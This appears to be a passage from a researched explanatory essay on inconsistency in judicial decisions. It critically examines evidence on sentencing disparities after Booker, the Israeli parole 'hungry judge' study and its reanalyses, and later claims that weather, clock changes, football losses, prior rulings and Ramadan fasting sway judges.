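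A better version of the argument still holds. Suppose two judges each sentence 100 people, all with a guideline minimum of 40 months. In each group, 20 people have circumstances that justify a sentence of only 20 months.

| Invented example | First judge's average | Second judge's average | Gap | Sentences that are too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges give everyone 40 months | 40 months | 40 months | 0 | 40 of 200 |
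| Only the first judge takes the circumstances into account | 36 months | 40 months | 4 months | 20 of 200 |
| Both judges take them into account | 36 months | 36 months | 0 | 0 of 200 |

When one judge starts considering the circumstances, the gap between the judges grows and the number of mistakes halves, much as in Fischman's imaginary court. The rise in disparity since 2000 therefore does not prove that sentencing got worse. The gap is still unfair to the 20 people whose cases went to the second judge, and this defence of the rise works only if the judges who sentenced outside the guideline range generally had good reasons.

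Some of the evidence makes that doubtful. After *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, judges appointed by Democratic presidents became more likely than Republican appointees in the same courthouse to go below the range, by 2.7 percentage points in cases where the prosecutor had not asked for a reduction. Offenders' circumstances do not depend on which president appointed the judge, so they are unlikely to explain this gap. Judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never sentenced under binding guidelines, were 4.6 points more likely than their colleagues to go below the range in such cases, and 2.4 points more likely to go above it across all cases. Still, these differences are modest, and party could be linked to how readily judges recognise a good reason for leniency.

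The evidence on race is more troubling. Cohen and Yang, who also relied on random assignment, found that the gap between the sentences of black defendants and similar non-black defendants was 3.0 months larger under Republican-appointed judges than under Democratic appointees. This difference grew when judges had more discretion. It is hard to see how better attention to individual circumstances would explain this difference between judges.

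Researchers disagree about whether *Booker* widened the overall racial gap in sentences. Yang concluded in another paper that it had. According to the Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission, Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi found no evidence of this and attributed much of the gap to prosecutors' decisions to bring charges with mandatory minimums. If they are right, making the guidelines mandatory again could widen the gap, because prosecutors' charges would then have more influence on sentences.

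This and Yang's findings on charging are reasons to look for remedies other than mandatory guidelines. Yang recommends stronger appellate review and an end to mandatory minimums. Divine would have Congress tell appeal courts to presume that a sentence far from those of similar offenders is unreasonable unless it is well justified. Judges could still respond to unusual circumstances, but they would have to explain their decisions. The presumption would work only as well as the definition of "similar", which the guidelines' critics and defenders have always disagreed about.

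### The amendment of November 2025

For two decades after *Booker*, judges followed three steps. They calculated the range, then considered whether the guidelines manual allowed a "departure" from it, and finally weighed the broader factors in the statute, which could lead to a "variance". An amendment that took effect on 1 November 2025 removed the second step but kept, in another form, the reduction for defendants who help prosecutors.

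The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) attributes this to judges' growing use of variances in place of departures. A 2008 Supreme Court decision, *Irizarry*, strengthened the trend by allowing judges to vary from the range without the advance notice that a departure required. In the 2010 survey, 65% of judges also said the departure rules were too narrow.

The amendment will probably change sentences little, because judges can still consider the same circumstances under the statute. It could widen or narrow the gaps between judges. The departure rules gave judges a shared list of reasons for sentencing outside the range, and without it their reasons may diverge further, but few judges were still using the list. TRAC's comparison ends almost five years before the change, so it provides only a baseline.

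The amendment also leaves the narrow ranges in place. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History of Federal Sentencing Law and Policy*, an essay written about twenty years after the decision, criticizes the Commission for never redesigning the guidelines for judges who are free to ignore them. Wider ranges might persuade more judges to stay within them, but would also permit larger differences between the judges who did.

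## The Israeli parole study and the dispute over meal breaks

Asylum grants and federal sentences vary from judge to judge. One judge's rulings can also vary from hour to hour, which is a form of occasion noise. The most famous evidence for this comes from parole hearings in Israel. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* that judges granted about 65% of prisoners' requests right after a meal break and almost none at the end of a session. Scopus, a database of academic citations, lists 1,012 works that cite the paper.

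Daniel Kahneman, who later co-wrote *Noise*, edited the paper for the journal. He then wrote in a bestseller that "tired and hungry judges tend to fall back on the easier default position". In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) lists many writers who cite the study to argue for software that helps judges decide, reasoning that machines do not get hungry. He thinks the evidence is too weak to support that argument.

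Danziger and colleagues observed that success rates fell as a session went on. They could conclude that a case's place in the session caused the fall only if the order of cases was random, or at least unrelated to the merits. They would also have needed a measure of hunger or fatigue to attribute the fall to either, and they had none.

### Fifty days of hearings

The study covers 1,112 rulings by eight judges on 50 days over ten months. The judges had been on the bench for an average of 22 years. They led two parole boards that served four large prisons and handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. A criminologist and a social worker sat with the judge and gave advice. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. In 78% of the cases, a prisoner was asking for parole. The rest were smaller requests, such as a transfer to another prison or the removal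 of a tracking device.

The judges stopped twice a day to eat, for a snack of a sandwich and fruit at around ten in the morning and for lunch at around one. The breaks lasted 38 and 57 minutes on average and divided the day into three sessions. A judge typically decided eight cases before the snack, 11 between the snack and lunch, and three or four after lunch. A case's ordinal position is its place in the sequence since the last break or the start of the day.

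In all three sessions, the success rate started at about 65%, fell to nearly zero and rose again after the break. All eight judges were more likely to rule for the prisoner at the start of a session than at the end. The pattern also held among similar prisoners. Among men with a rehabilitation plan who had never been in prison before, between 52% and 63% succeeded if they were among the first three cases of a session, compared with between 9% and 27% if they were among the last three. The rates within each range varied with how long the men had served.

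The "nearly zero" figure is based on few rulings. Some sessions had two cases and one had 28, so only long sessions have late positions. Danziger and colleagues left the last 5% of cases out of their graph for this reason, but the remaining late positions are not much better supported.

To check whether weaker cases came later, the researchers used logistic regression, the method GAO applied to asylum decisions, controlling for the judge, the seriousness of the crime, months served, earlier prison terms, the availability of a rehabilitation programme, and the prisoner's sex and ethnicity. Compared with cases heard fourth or later in the same session, the first case of the day had 2.3 times the odds of success, the first after the snack 2.9 times, and the first after lunch nearly 18 times, though the last figure is imprecise because the afternoons were so short. Six of the nine early positions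 (the first three in each session) had a statistically significant advantage.

Judges who had already granted a higher share of requests that day were more likely to grant the next one. Some versions of the analysis also included this share in case judges were working to a quota and refused everyone once they had filled it, which would have produced the opposite pattern.

### Postponements counted as refusals

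Judges rejected 64.2% of the requests, but 48.4% of these rejections were postponements, which delayed the case by about a month on average. Postponements therefore made up about 31% of all rulings, final refusals 33% and favourable rulings 36%. Judges granted 52% of the requests they did not postpone.

Danziger and colleagues counted a postponement as a refusal because it keeps the prisoner in prison. Timor and Elisha (2021), who observed Israeli parole hearings and interviewed board members for *Long Road to Freedom*, list postponed hearings and late documents among the things that delay release. But a judge who postpones a case because a report has not arrived would do the same just after a meal, and is not avoiding a harder decision.

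Whether postponements count as refusals can greatly change the size of the fall in the success rate. Suppose that late in their sessions judges grant 20 of 100 requests, refuse 30 and postpone 50. The success rate is 20% if postponements count as refusals and 40% if they are left out. Leaving them out can also distort the result, since a tired judge might postpone a case to avoid deciding it.

### The case for random order

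Danziger and colleagues did not assign the cases to positions, so they had to argue that nobody else had ordered them to favour prisoners heard early. They wrote that the order depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited in a room from which they could not see the hearings and left through a different door, so they did not know how many cases had gone before or when the judge had eaten. The researchers also surveyed lawyers and board members, and neither group was aware that position made a difference.

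The judge chose when to break, but a clerk handed over the details of each case only when the prisoner appeared, so the judge could not time breaks around the merits of upcoming cases. The type of case just decided did not predict whether a break followed. Prisoners who appeared before and after breaks had similar recorded characteristics. Those with more previous prison terms tended to appear slightly later in the day, but not later within a session.

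These are good arguments against deliberate manipulation but weaker ones against accidental sorting. A lawyer's arrival cannot determine the place in the order of a prisoner who has no lawyer, and in later records from the same boards, only about 40% of prisoners had one. Lawyers who arrive early may also differ from those who arrive late, or have better cases. The records held a few facts about each prisoner, and the 2011 paper did not account for whether he had a lawyer.

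### Prisoners without lawyers

Six months after publishing the study, the journal printed a one-page letter by Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011). They had examined the original data, obtained 227 more decisions from 12 hearing days, and interviewed nine people involved in the hearings, including three lawyers and a parole judge. The interviewees told them the order of cases was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and start on another prison after it. Within each session, prisoners without lawyers usually came last.

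In Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's additional data, prisoners without lawyers succeeded 15% of the time and those with lawyers 35%. The success rate will therefore fall during a session that begins with represented prisoners and ends with unrepresented ones, even if the judge never tires. The researchers also noted that one lawyer often represented several prisoners and chose the order in which to present them. A sensible lawyer might begin with the strongest cases. When the researchers excluded postponements, the success rate fell from 75% to 42%, rather than to near zero.

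Legal representation can't explain the whole pattern. Even if every prisoner heard early had a lawyer and every prisoner heard late had none, the approval rate would fall by only 20 percentage points, from 35% to 15%, while the published fall was about 60 points. The additional decisions also had no record of case order, so the claim that prisoners without lawyers came last relied on what the interviewees said.

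The original team replied that the order of cases did not depend on the prison, that lawyers with several clients were too rare to matter, and that the fall remained when they added legal representation to the regression. Chatziathanasiou finds this inconclusive. The team had data on the prison of origin for only five of the 50 days. They also did not report how large the fall was after accounting for lawyers, and it could have shrunk a lot while remaining statistically significant.

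### A judge who watches the clock

Favourable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21, because a judge who releases someone has more to explain. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, worked out how this difference affects the statistics if judges try not to start a long case just before a break.

He simulated a judge who never gets tired or makes a mistake. The program generated 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserved a favourable ruling, as in the real data. Each case received a random length, drawn in the main version from a bell curve centred on 7.37 or 5.21 minutes, with a standard deviation of two minutes. The judge worked through the cases in sessions of up to an hour. If the next case would have run past the hour, the judge took a break and began the next session with that case.

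With 15 minutes left, almost any case fits. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Out of 100 cases, 36 are favourable and about four of those fit, while 64 are unfavourable and about 29 of those fit. So only about 13% of the cases the judge can still hear are favourable. The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of time, using his averages and standard deviation.

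| Minutes left in the session | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Favourable share of the cases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

The table uses minutes and the published graph uses each case's position in the session, but the two are related. At six minutes a case, a judge hears about ten cases in an hour. The judge can reach a twelfth in that hour only if the earlier ones went quickly, and the twelfth must be quick as well. Late positions therefore contain many short cases, most of which are refusals.

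The same mechanism raises the success rate after a break, because cases that did not fit before the break are heard then. If the judge stops with five minutes left, the case carried over has a 48% chance of a favourable ruling, compared with 36% for cases in general. In the simulation, the success rate began each session at about 45% and fell towards zero, even though the judge decided every case correctly.

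A judge who behaves this way needs some idea of how long the next case will take, but does not have to foresee the ruling. Danziger and colleagues said that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Glöckner replied that a thick file, the kind of request or the sight of a particular lawyer might be enough, and that a clerk could pass on such hints without meaning to.

He also tried a version in which the judge has no foresight and stops after a case has run past the hour. The slope disappeared, but it returned, at about 15 percentage points, when he dropped the last 5% of cases in each session and made each ruling slightly resemble the one before. Long cases are more often favourable, and the case that runs past the hour is more often a long one, so dropping the end of the session tends to remove a favourable ruling. However, Danziger and colleagues describe dropping the last 5% only for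 their graphs. If their regressions used every case, the cut cannot explain the regression results.

Glöckner acknowledges that his simulation does not fully match the real data. The real success rate began at 65%, well above his 45%. It was also high for the first case of the day, and judges are unlikely to have carried cases over from one day to the next, when a different panel might be sitting. The real curves also fell more smoothly than his. He thinks clock-watching could account for 15 to 45 percentage points of the fall, depending on how much a judge can foresee. He could not check this against the actual rulings. The original team was willing to share them, but the people who had given the team access did not allow it.

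### New rulings from the same boards

In August 2025, two of the three original researchers published new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) studied whether early release makes people more or less likely to return to prison. They needed a factor that affects release but is unrelated to the prisoner, and ordinal position seemed to qualify. Before using it, they had to show that it did affect release.

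They began with 2,360 cases from 2005, 2006 and 2008 and left out 779 postponements, a third of the total. They also removed settled cases, requests that were not for parole, prisoners sentenced to more than eight years, and those with missing or contradictory records.

| | 2011 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings | 1,112 | 804 |
| Days of hearings | 50 | 82 |
| Requests | Parole and changes to conditions | New requests for parole |
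| Postponements | Counted as refusals | Left out |
| Overall success rate | 36% | 58% |
| Success rate within a session | From about 65% to nearly zero | From about 60% to about 30% |

The fall is about half as large as before. Even 30 points may overstate the effect, because it compares the first prisoner with the few who came twentieth or later. Elsewhere in the paper, Meier and colleagues estimate the advantage of an early position at up to 20 points. In their regression, each additional place in the queue lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. The tenth prisoner in a session was therefore about 12 points less likely to get parole than the first, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 18.

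The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely than later ones to have a lawyer, so Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were right that the order was not random with respect to lawyers. Prisoners with lawyers were 18 points more likely to get parole, other things being equal. Multiplying the two gives about three points, a small part of the difference in parole rates between early and later prisoners. The fall also appeared when Meier and colleagues looked only at prisoners with lawyers, or only at those without, and when they weighted cases so that lawyers were equally common throughout. Accounting for the prison each prisoner came from changed little.

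Meier and colleagues' tests of the clock-watching explanation are less decisive. If judges saved long cases for after the break, cases early in a session should take longer than later ones. They found no such difference, but their margin of error is wide enough that the tenth case could have been more than two minutes shorter than the first. Favourable and unfavourable rulings differ in length by only two minutes.

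They also repeated the analysis without the last five minutes of each session, and the fall was about as large. It was smaller but still clear when they left out either the first three cases or the last three. These are better tests, because clock-watching should matter most near a break. But each test removes only half of the mechanism, leaving either the carried-over cases at the start of a session or the short cases at the end.

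How the cases were ordered is a harder problem. The 2011 account was that the order depended on the lawyers' arrival. In 2025, Meier and colleagues wrote that, according to officials, the Israel Prison Service set the order randomly, and that traffic and late prison vans sometimes disrupted it. Neither account fits easily with the interviews in the 2011 letter, which described cases grouped by prison, with prisoners without lawyers at the end. A random order would also not have put more prisoners with lawyers at the front.

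Meier and colleagues checked 12 characteristics, and 11 of them, including behaviour in prison and the number of prison terms, did not change noticeably with a case's position. Their records lack some facts that judges must consider under Israeli law, such as pending charges against the prisoner and the experts' opinion of his conduct. They calculate that such unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain away the fall in parole.

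Their own main result raises concern about hidden differences between prisoners. Those who appeared later were more likely to return to prison, by about one percentage point for each place in the queue. If the order was random, this must be because fewer of them got parole. The estimate then implies that early release cuts a prisoner's chance of returning by 64 percentage points, at least for those whose release depended on their position. Overall, 42% of prisoners returned. Parole usually removed the last third of a sentence, and the median sentence was 14 months.

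An effect that large would be remarkable, but the confidence interval runs from 13 to 115 points, so the true effect may be much smaller. Meier and colleagues point to a study from Argentina in which electronic tagging instead of prison cut reoffending by nearly half. But the result would also make sense if the prisoners who came later were worse risks from the start, in ways recorded in their files but not in the data. Judges would then have had good reason to refuse more of them.

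Levav and Avnaim worked on both papers, so they have an interest in the outcome. That does not make the tests wrong, but an outside team would have to repeat them to settle doubts about how the researchers selected 804 rulings from 2,360. The confidentiality agreement with the courts bars the researchers from sharing the data.

### Mental depletion as the explanation

Danziger and colleagues suggested that deciding case after case tires judges mentally. According to the theory of mental depletion, decisions draw on a limited mental resource, which rest, food or a better mood can restore. A depleted judge would prefer the option that takes less effort, which for a parole board is leaving the prisoner in prison. As evidence that refusing is easier, they noted that refusals had shorter hearings and shorter written decisions, which averaged 47 words, compared with 90 for favourable rulings.

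The researchers acknowledged that they had not measured the judges' mental resources or mood. They also could not separate the effects of food and rest, because the judges ate during every break. People get hungrier as time passes, however many cases they have decided. But when the researchers included both time since the break and the number of cases in one regression, only the number of cases mattered. This is only weak evidence against hunger as the explanation, because the two variables were closely correlated.

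Glöckner objected that the effect was far too large for depletion to explain. A success rate of 65% means odds of about 1.9 to 1, and a rate of 5% means odds of about 0.05 to 1, so the odds fall by a factor of 35. That corresponds to a *d* of 1.96, where *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. One review of laboratory studies of depletion, after correcting for unpublished failures, estimated a *d* between -0.10 and 0.25. When 23 laboratories ran the same experiment with 2,142 people, they found a *d* of 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

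The psychologist Daniel Lakens, quoted by Chatziathanasiou, argued that if hunger affected people this strongly, "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45." This is a fair objection to hunger as the explanation, but the success rates could still be correct, since lawyers, postponements and clock-watching could all have added to a smaller effect of fatigue. A morning of real parole cases may also tire people more than a short laboratory task, as Glöckner concedes. The objection is weaker against the 2025 data, where the fall is much less extreme.

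*A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion* (Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta, 2019) is the only detailed outside test of the theory on the original rulings. The researchers obtained the data from Levav and reproduced the fall within sessions. They then noticed a further implication of the theory. If granting parole depletes a judge more than refusing it, a judge who has just granted several requests should be less likely to grant the next one than a judge who has just refused several.

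The pooled data contradict this prediction. Meier and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a judge who had granted parole to the previous prisoner was more likely to grant it again, and they saw the same pattern in their own data. When Daljord and colleagues let the process differ from judge to judge, they could firmly reject the theory for only some of the judges. Overall they found little support for it, but they leave open the possibility that judges tire in some more general way, without favourable rulings being especially draining.

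Daljord and colleagues' test assumes that the order of cases is random, which they say they cannot check. If similar cases tended to follow one another, for instance because one lawyer brought three strong clients in a row, favourable rulings would come in runs regardless of the judge's mental state. Such runs could hide the effect they were looking for. The runs would also suggest that the order was not random, which would be a more serious problem for the 2011 paper than a failed theory of depletion.

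### What remains of the claim

The fall in favorable rulings is real. It appears in two sets of records, and outsiders who analyzed the first set also found it. But the records don't establish that a meal raised a prisoner's chances from nearly zero to 65%, because those figures count postponements together with refusals, and the near-zero figure relies on a small number of unusually long sessions.

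The more defensible figure is the gap of about 12 points between the first and the tenth prisoner. That would still be a serious injustice if a prisoner's place in the queue were the only cause. However, the gap is small compared with the differences between asylum judges in the same building, and it may shrink further if the later prisoners were worse risks. The only evidence that hunger played a part is that the judges ate during their breaks.

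Better data could settle much of this dispute. According to Meier and colleagues, a separate body within Israel's courts administration now sets the order of cases. If it did so at random and kept a record, researchers could compare prisoners heard early and late without arguing about whether transport, lawyers or waiting rooms had influenced the order. Fixing break times in advance would prevent judges from timing breaks around the cases ahead, provided that they could not move a long case from before lunch to after it.

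## Claims that weather, sport, sleep and earlier cases sway judges

Since the Israeli parole study, researchers have searched large archives of dated rulings for other irrelevant factors that might influence judges. Meier and colleagues list studies claiming that judges rule more harshly after terrorist attacks, are more lenient on a defendant's birthday and give longer sentences to defendants who share the judge's first initial. The parole dispute was largely about whether the order of cases was random. Several of the later studies avoid that problem because they look at factors such as weather and football results, which don't depend on the cases being heard. Their main weakness is that researchers can choose from so many possible factors.

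### How chance produces findings

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Suppose twenty teams each test a different factor that has no influence on judges, such as the phase of the moon. Each team has a 5% chance of a significant result, so on average one of the twenty (20 × 0.05) will report an effect that does not exist. The chance that at least one team does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If a journal publishes one such false result and the other nineteen teams drop theirs, readers see only one apparently sound study.

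The same thing can happen within a single study, because a researcher has to decide which cases to leave out, which other influences to adjust for and how to measure the outcome. In *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* (Roodman, 2025), the economist David Roodman uses "filtration" for every way in which significant results reach readers more often than others. This can happen without cheating, since a researcher may honestly prefer the version of an analysis that "works", and an editor may prefer papers that other people will cite.

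### Outdoor temperature and asylum

*Temperature and Decisions* (Heyes and Saberian, 2019) matched about 207,000 US asylum cases from 2000 to 2004 with the weather outside the courthouse. It adjusted for the judge, the applicant's nationality, air pollution and what was normal for the city at that time of year. Judges decide cases in air-conditioned buildings, yet on a day 10°F (5.6°C) warmer, applicants were 1.075 percentage points less likely to win asylum, a fall of 6.55% relative to the average grant rate.

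The estimate was almost four standard errors from zero, so chance is a poor explanation even if this was the best result of twenty tests. The effect also nearly vanished when Heyes and Saberian used the temperature of the day before or after, but Roodman points out that this check cannot distinguish a real effect from a chance correlation that someone has selected. Either one would usually disappear when the weather is shifted by a day.

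In *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"* (2022), the legal scholar Holger Spamann identified more basic problems in the data. Seven courts had weather or pollution readings from the wrong place. Arlington, Virginia, for example, had readings from Arlington, Texas. Heyes and Saberian had averaged the weather from 6 am to 4 pm in Greenwich time rather than local time. They had also counted withdrawn and abandoned claims, 27% of the total, as denials, although applicants make those decisions. After Spamann corrected these errors and handled the pollution data differently, the estimated fall shrank to 0.39 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.12 to a rise of 0.34.

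Heyes and Saberian thought they had hearing dates, but their records gave the date on which each case was completed. Courts set hearing dates long in advance, so the weather on those days is unrelated to the case. The same may not be true of completion dates. In 40% of the cases that judges granted or denied, the completion date was later than the last hearing, and the judge may have chosen it. Spamann suggested to Roodman that judges who dislike refusing people to their faces may put off denials and write them later, perhaps on hot days when they would rather stay indoors, which could make heat falsely appear to cause denials. Both this explanation and the theory that heat affects judges in air-conditioned buildings are speculative.

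Spamann then extended the analysis to 1990–2019 and used hearing dates. Across 606,754 cases, a day 10°F warmer *raised* the chance of asylum by 0.30 points. This result was statistically significant by one standard method of calculating the margin of error, but Spamann preferred a more cautious method, whose interval included zero, and concluded that there was probably no effect. He also found no effect in federal sentencing. Across 471,897 cases from 1992 to 2003, a day 10°F warmer changed the chance of prison by 0.12 points, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.35.

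In *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions" and Reply to Spamann* (2022), Heyes and Saberian accepted several corrections but described their main results as "qualitatively unchanged". Roodman shows that this depended on a new decision to leave out Chinese applicants, about a quarter of the sample. The estimated fall was 0.97 points without them, about two standard errors from zero, but only 0.37 points when they were included, which could easily be due to chance.

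Heyes and Saberian justified excluding Chinese applicants by pointing to a special rule for people fleeing forced abortion or sterilisation, which most successful Chinese applicants relied on. They apparently reasoned that the rule's clearer criteria gave judges less discretion, so heat could influence their decisions less. Roodman found no sign that judges had less discretion in these cases, since their grant rates varied as widely for Chinese applicants as for others. When he applied Heyes and Saberian's revised method to Chinese applicants alone, heat seemed to make judges much more lenient. Nobody has explained why heat would have opposite effects on decisions about Chinese applicants and others.

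Heyes and Saberian had also reported that heat reduced parole grants in California. In their corrected analysis of hearings from 2012 to 2015, a 10°F rise in temperature lowered the chance of parole by 3.6 percentage points. Roodman repeated the analysis for 2016 to 2019 and found a fall of 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. He concluded that filtration was the only viable explanation for the full set of results. The original analysis included six weather variables and three pollutants, and in related studies Heyes, Saberian and others had treated pollution as the cause and adjusted for temperature. If nine independent factors have no effect, there is a 37% chance that at least one will appear statistically significant at the 5% level.

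Roodman's conclusion is convincing for American asylum cases, where coding errors explain much of the original result. It does not rule out an effect of heat elsewhere. An Australian study of criminal cases found essentially no effect, but one in Texas found fewer dismissals and longer sentences on days above 90°F. In India, *Temperature and convictions* (Craigie and colleagues, 2023) reports more convictions on hotter days. Craigie and colleagues could not tell whether heat affected judges directly or changed how witnesses, defendants or prosecutors behaved.

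### The Monday after the clock change

Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017), in *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers*, tested whether judges punish more severely when tired from losing an hour of sleep as clocks go forward in spring. They compared the length of federal sentences given on the Monday after the change with those given on the Mondays a week earlier and a week later, from 1992 to 2003. They left out probation and community confinement, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Switching to Daylight Saving Time May Lead to Harsher Legal Sentences*. Sentences on the "sleepy Monday" were about 5% longer.

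The clock change does not depend on who is due for sentencing, so the comparison is reasonable in principle. But the period included only twelve such Mondays, one a year, and something else may have been unusual about a few of them. The reported probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 0.5%. If twenty teams had each tested an irrelevant factor against that stricter standard, the probability of at least one false finding would have been less than 10%. The number of factors tested is therefore a weaker explanation for this result than the choices made within the analysis.

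Spamann (2018), in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, found that Cho and colleagues described one statistical model but reported results from another. The model they described was better in theory but gave no significant result. The effect was also not significant without their adjustments for the characteristics of each case, as they had acknowledged in a note. Spamann's working version (2017) adds that the published result depended on transforming the data and leaving out some cases, and that the original article made neither clear.

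Looking only at prison terms can also make a lenient judge appear harsh. Suppose a judge gives nine offenders 40 months each and a tenth two months, for an average of 36.2 months. If the judge instead gives the tenth offender probation, the average prison term rises to 40 months, although nobody received a harsher sentence. This may have happened on the Mondays after clocks go forward, because Spamann's working version reports the opposite pattern on a second measure of harshness. In his published comment, the effect became much smaller and was no longer significant once he accounted for the decision whether to imprison.

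He also checked sentences from 2004 to 2016, which Cho and colleagues had not used, and did not find the effect. In the working version, sentences on sleepy Mondays in those years were shorter on average. In August 2025, Meier and colleagues still cited the original claim, along with the temperature study, as research suggesting that judges who are tired or in a bad mood rule more harshly.

### Football losses in Louisiana

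The football study has held up better so far. In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, Eren and Mocan (2018) examined how Louisiana judges sentenced young offenders after football games played by Louisiana State University (LSU), whose team has a huge following in the state. Their data covered 9,234 cases of first-time offenders, decided by 209 judges between 1996 and 2012. Each sentence was a number of days in custody or on probation.

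Eren and Mocan used bookmakers' predictions to separate surprising results from expected ones. LSU was the favourite by at least four points in 122 Saturday games and lost 14 of them. In the working weeks after those 14 losses, sentences were 32 days longer than after games that LSU won as the favourite, or about 6% of the average sentence of 514 days. The 95% confidence interval is about 6 to 58 days. Unexpected wins had no clear effect, nor did losses in close games, and no result changed how often judges chose custody over probation.

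Clerks assigned the cases to judges at random. Decisions came an average of 58 days after the first court hearing, so the offences and charges could not have been a reaction to the game. Judges decided more cases in the weeks after upset losses, an average of 56 compared with 44 in weeks without a game, but leaving out the busiest weeks did not change the result. The records exclude the roughly 20% of cases that judges dismissed. If an upset loss also affected which cases they dismissed, the offenders sentenced that week would not be fully comparable with those sentenced in other weeks.

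Eren and Mocan had less freedom than usual in defining a surprise, because they took their categories and the four-point cutoff from an earlier study of football and domestic violence. That study had also found an effect of unexpected losses but not of unexpected wins. But the effect in Eren and Mocan's study came from only 14 games. They repeated the analysis 209 times, leaving out one judge each time, and the result stayed significant each time. Leaving out one game at a time would be a harder test, because a few unusual weeks could affect the result more than any one judge.

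As a further check, they looked for effects of games played by five prominent teams from other parts of the country. Unexpected wins and losses by these teams made no significant difference to sentences in Louisiana. Close losses by Miami appeared to add 38 days, more than LSU's upset losses did, and this result was significant at the 5% level. It is probably due to chance, because the check involved 15 comparisons, three for each team, and about one in twenty should look significant by chance alone.

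The strongest evidence for an emotional cause is that judges with an undergraduate degree from LSU added 72 days after an upset loss, while judges from other universities added only 11. The difference falls just short of significance at the 5% level. Eren and Mocan also tested this difference separately in six groups, such as felonies and black defendants. It was in the same direction in all six but not significant in any. A degree from LSU's law school made no noticeable difference, which Eren and Mocan explain by saying that undergraduates are younger and more impressionable. This explanation would be more convincing if they had predicted the pattern beforehand.

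The racial finding is also uncertain. Upset losses added 43 days for black defendants and five for white defendants, but Eren and Mocan report that this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

Even if the effect is real, 32 days may be too high. With a standard error of 13 days, only an estimate of at least 26 days could be significant at the 5% level. If the true effect were ten days, any study of this size that found a significant increase would overstate it by a factor of at least 2.6. The estimate also depends on the choice of method. ABA Journal's *Louisiana juveniles got longer sentences after unexpected LSU football losses, study finds* reports that the working paper put the effect at 63 days when LSU had been ranked among the top ten teams. The published article put it at 50 days.

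Eren and Mocan posted a replication package in 2019, but no independent reanalysis appears to have followed. Spamann criticised the other two studies but is not opposed to such claims in principle. According to Eren and Mocan, he and Daniel Chen reported in 2014 that asylum grant rates varied with the success of the local professional football team.

### The case before

*Decision Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), also by Chen, with Moskowitz and Shue, examined whether judges avoid long runs of the same ruling. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that after several heads in a row, a coin is due to land on tails. A judge who has just granted asylum several times might similarly feel that the next claim is probably weak, although the applicants' stories are unrelated.

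Chen and colleagues found that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to deny a claim if they had granted the one before. They found a similar pattern among loan officers and baseball umpires. Results from three professions are more persuasive than a single result, but they all came from one team, and no outside team is known to have reproduced the asylum finding.

Unlike the weather, the previous ruling is not independent of the current case, because the same judge decides both and someone has to order the cases. But the most likely kind of sorting would work against the finding, because putting similar claims together would make grants tend to follow grants, as they did in the Israeli parole hearings.

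Short records can produce false reversals, however. If a judge grants five of ten claims in random order, the claim after a grant succeeds 44% of the time, because only four of the other nine claims are grants. The claim after a denial succeeds 56% of the time. The judge seems to avoid runs even though the order is random. With 500 claims, the gap shrinks from 11 points to 0.2, which is too small to explain a 3.3-point effect among judges with long records.

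The gambler's fallacy is only one possible reason for a judge to deny a claim after granting earlier ones. The judge may also be trying to keep to a rough quota, or an unusually strong earlier claim may make an ordinary one look weak by comparison. The applicant would be unlucky whatever the cause, but reminding judges that claims are independent would only help with the fallacy.

### Judges who fast

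Observant Muslims do not eat or drink during daylight in Ramadan. *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) analysed about half a million criminal cases decided by roughly 10,000 judges over half a century. It found that judges were more lenient when fasting, the opposite of what would be expected if hunger made them harsh. According to Daily Sabah's *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient*, Muslim judges acquitted about 40% more defendants in Ramadan than in other months, while non-Muslim judges showed no such increase.

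The comparison has several strengths. Courts assigned cases at random. Ramadan starts about 11 days earlier each year, so over fifty years it falls in every season, and the length of the fast also varies with latitude. Each additional hour without food and water made an acquittal 10% more likely. Long fasts coincide with summer heat, but heat affects non-Muslim judges too.

This is good evidence against the simple claim that hungry judges are harsh, but weaker evidence for rejecting the mental depletion theory that tired judges take the easier option. Acquitting may be easier than convicting and then choosing a sentence, so under that theory, tired judges might even acquit more often.

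Ramadan also changes more than judges' meals, and may affect their sleep and mood. In Phys.org's *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), one of the researchers suggests that the cause may be "the idea of clemency inherent in the Muslim ritual", and compares it to the spirit of Christmas. The effect of each extra hour of fasting suggests the fast itself matters, but a longer fast may also be a more intense religious experience. To isolate hunger, a researcher would need to study judges who go without food for non-religious reasons.

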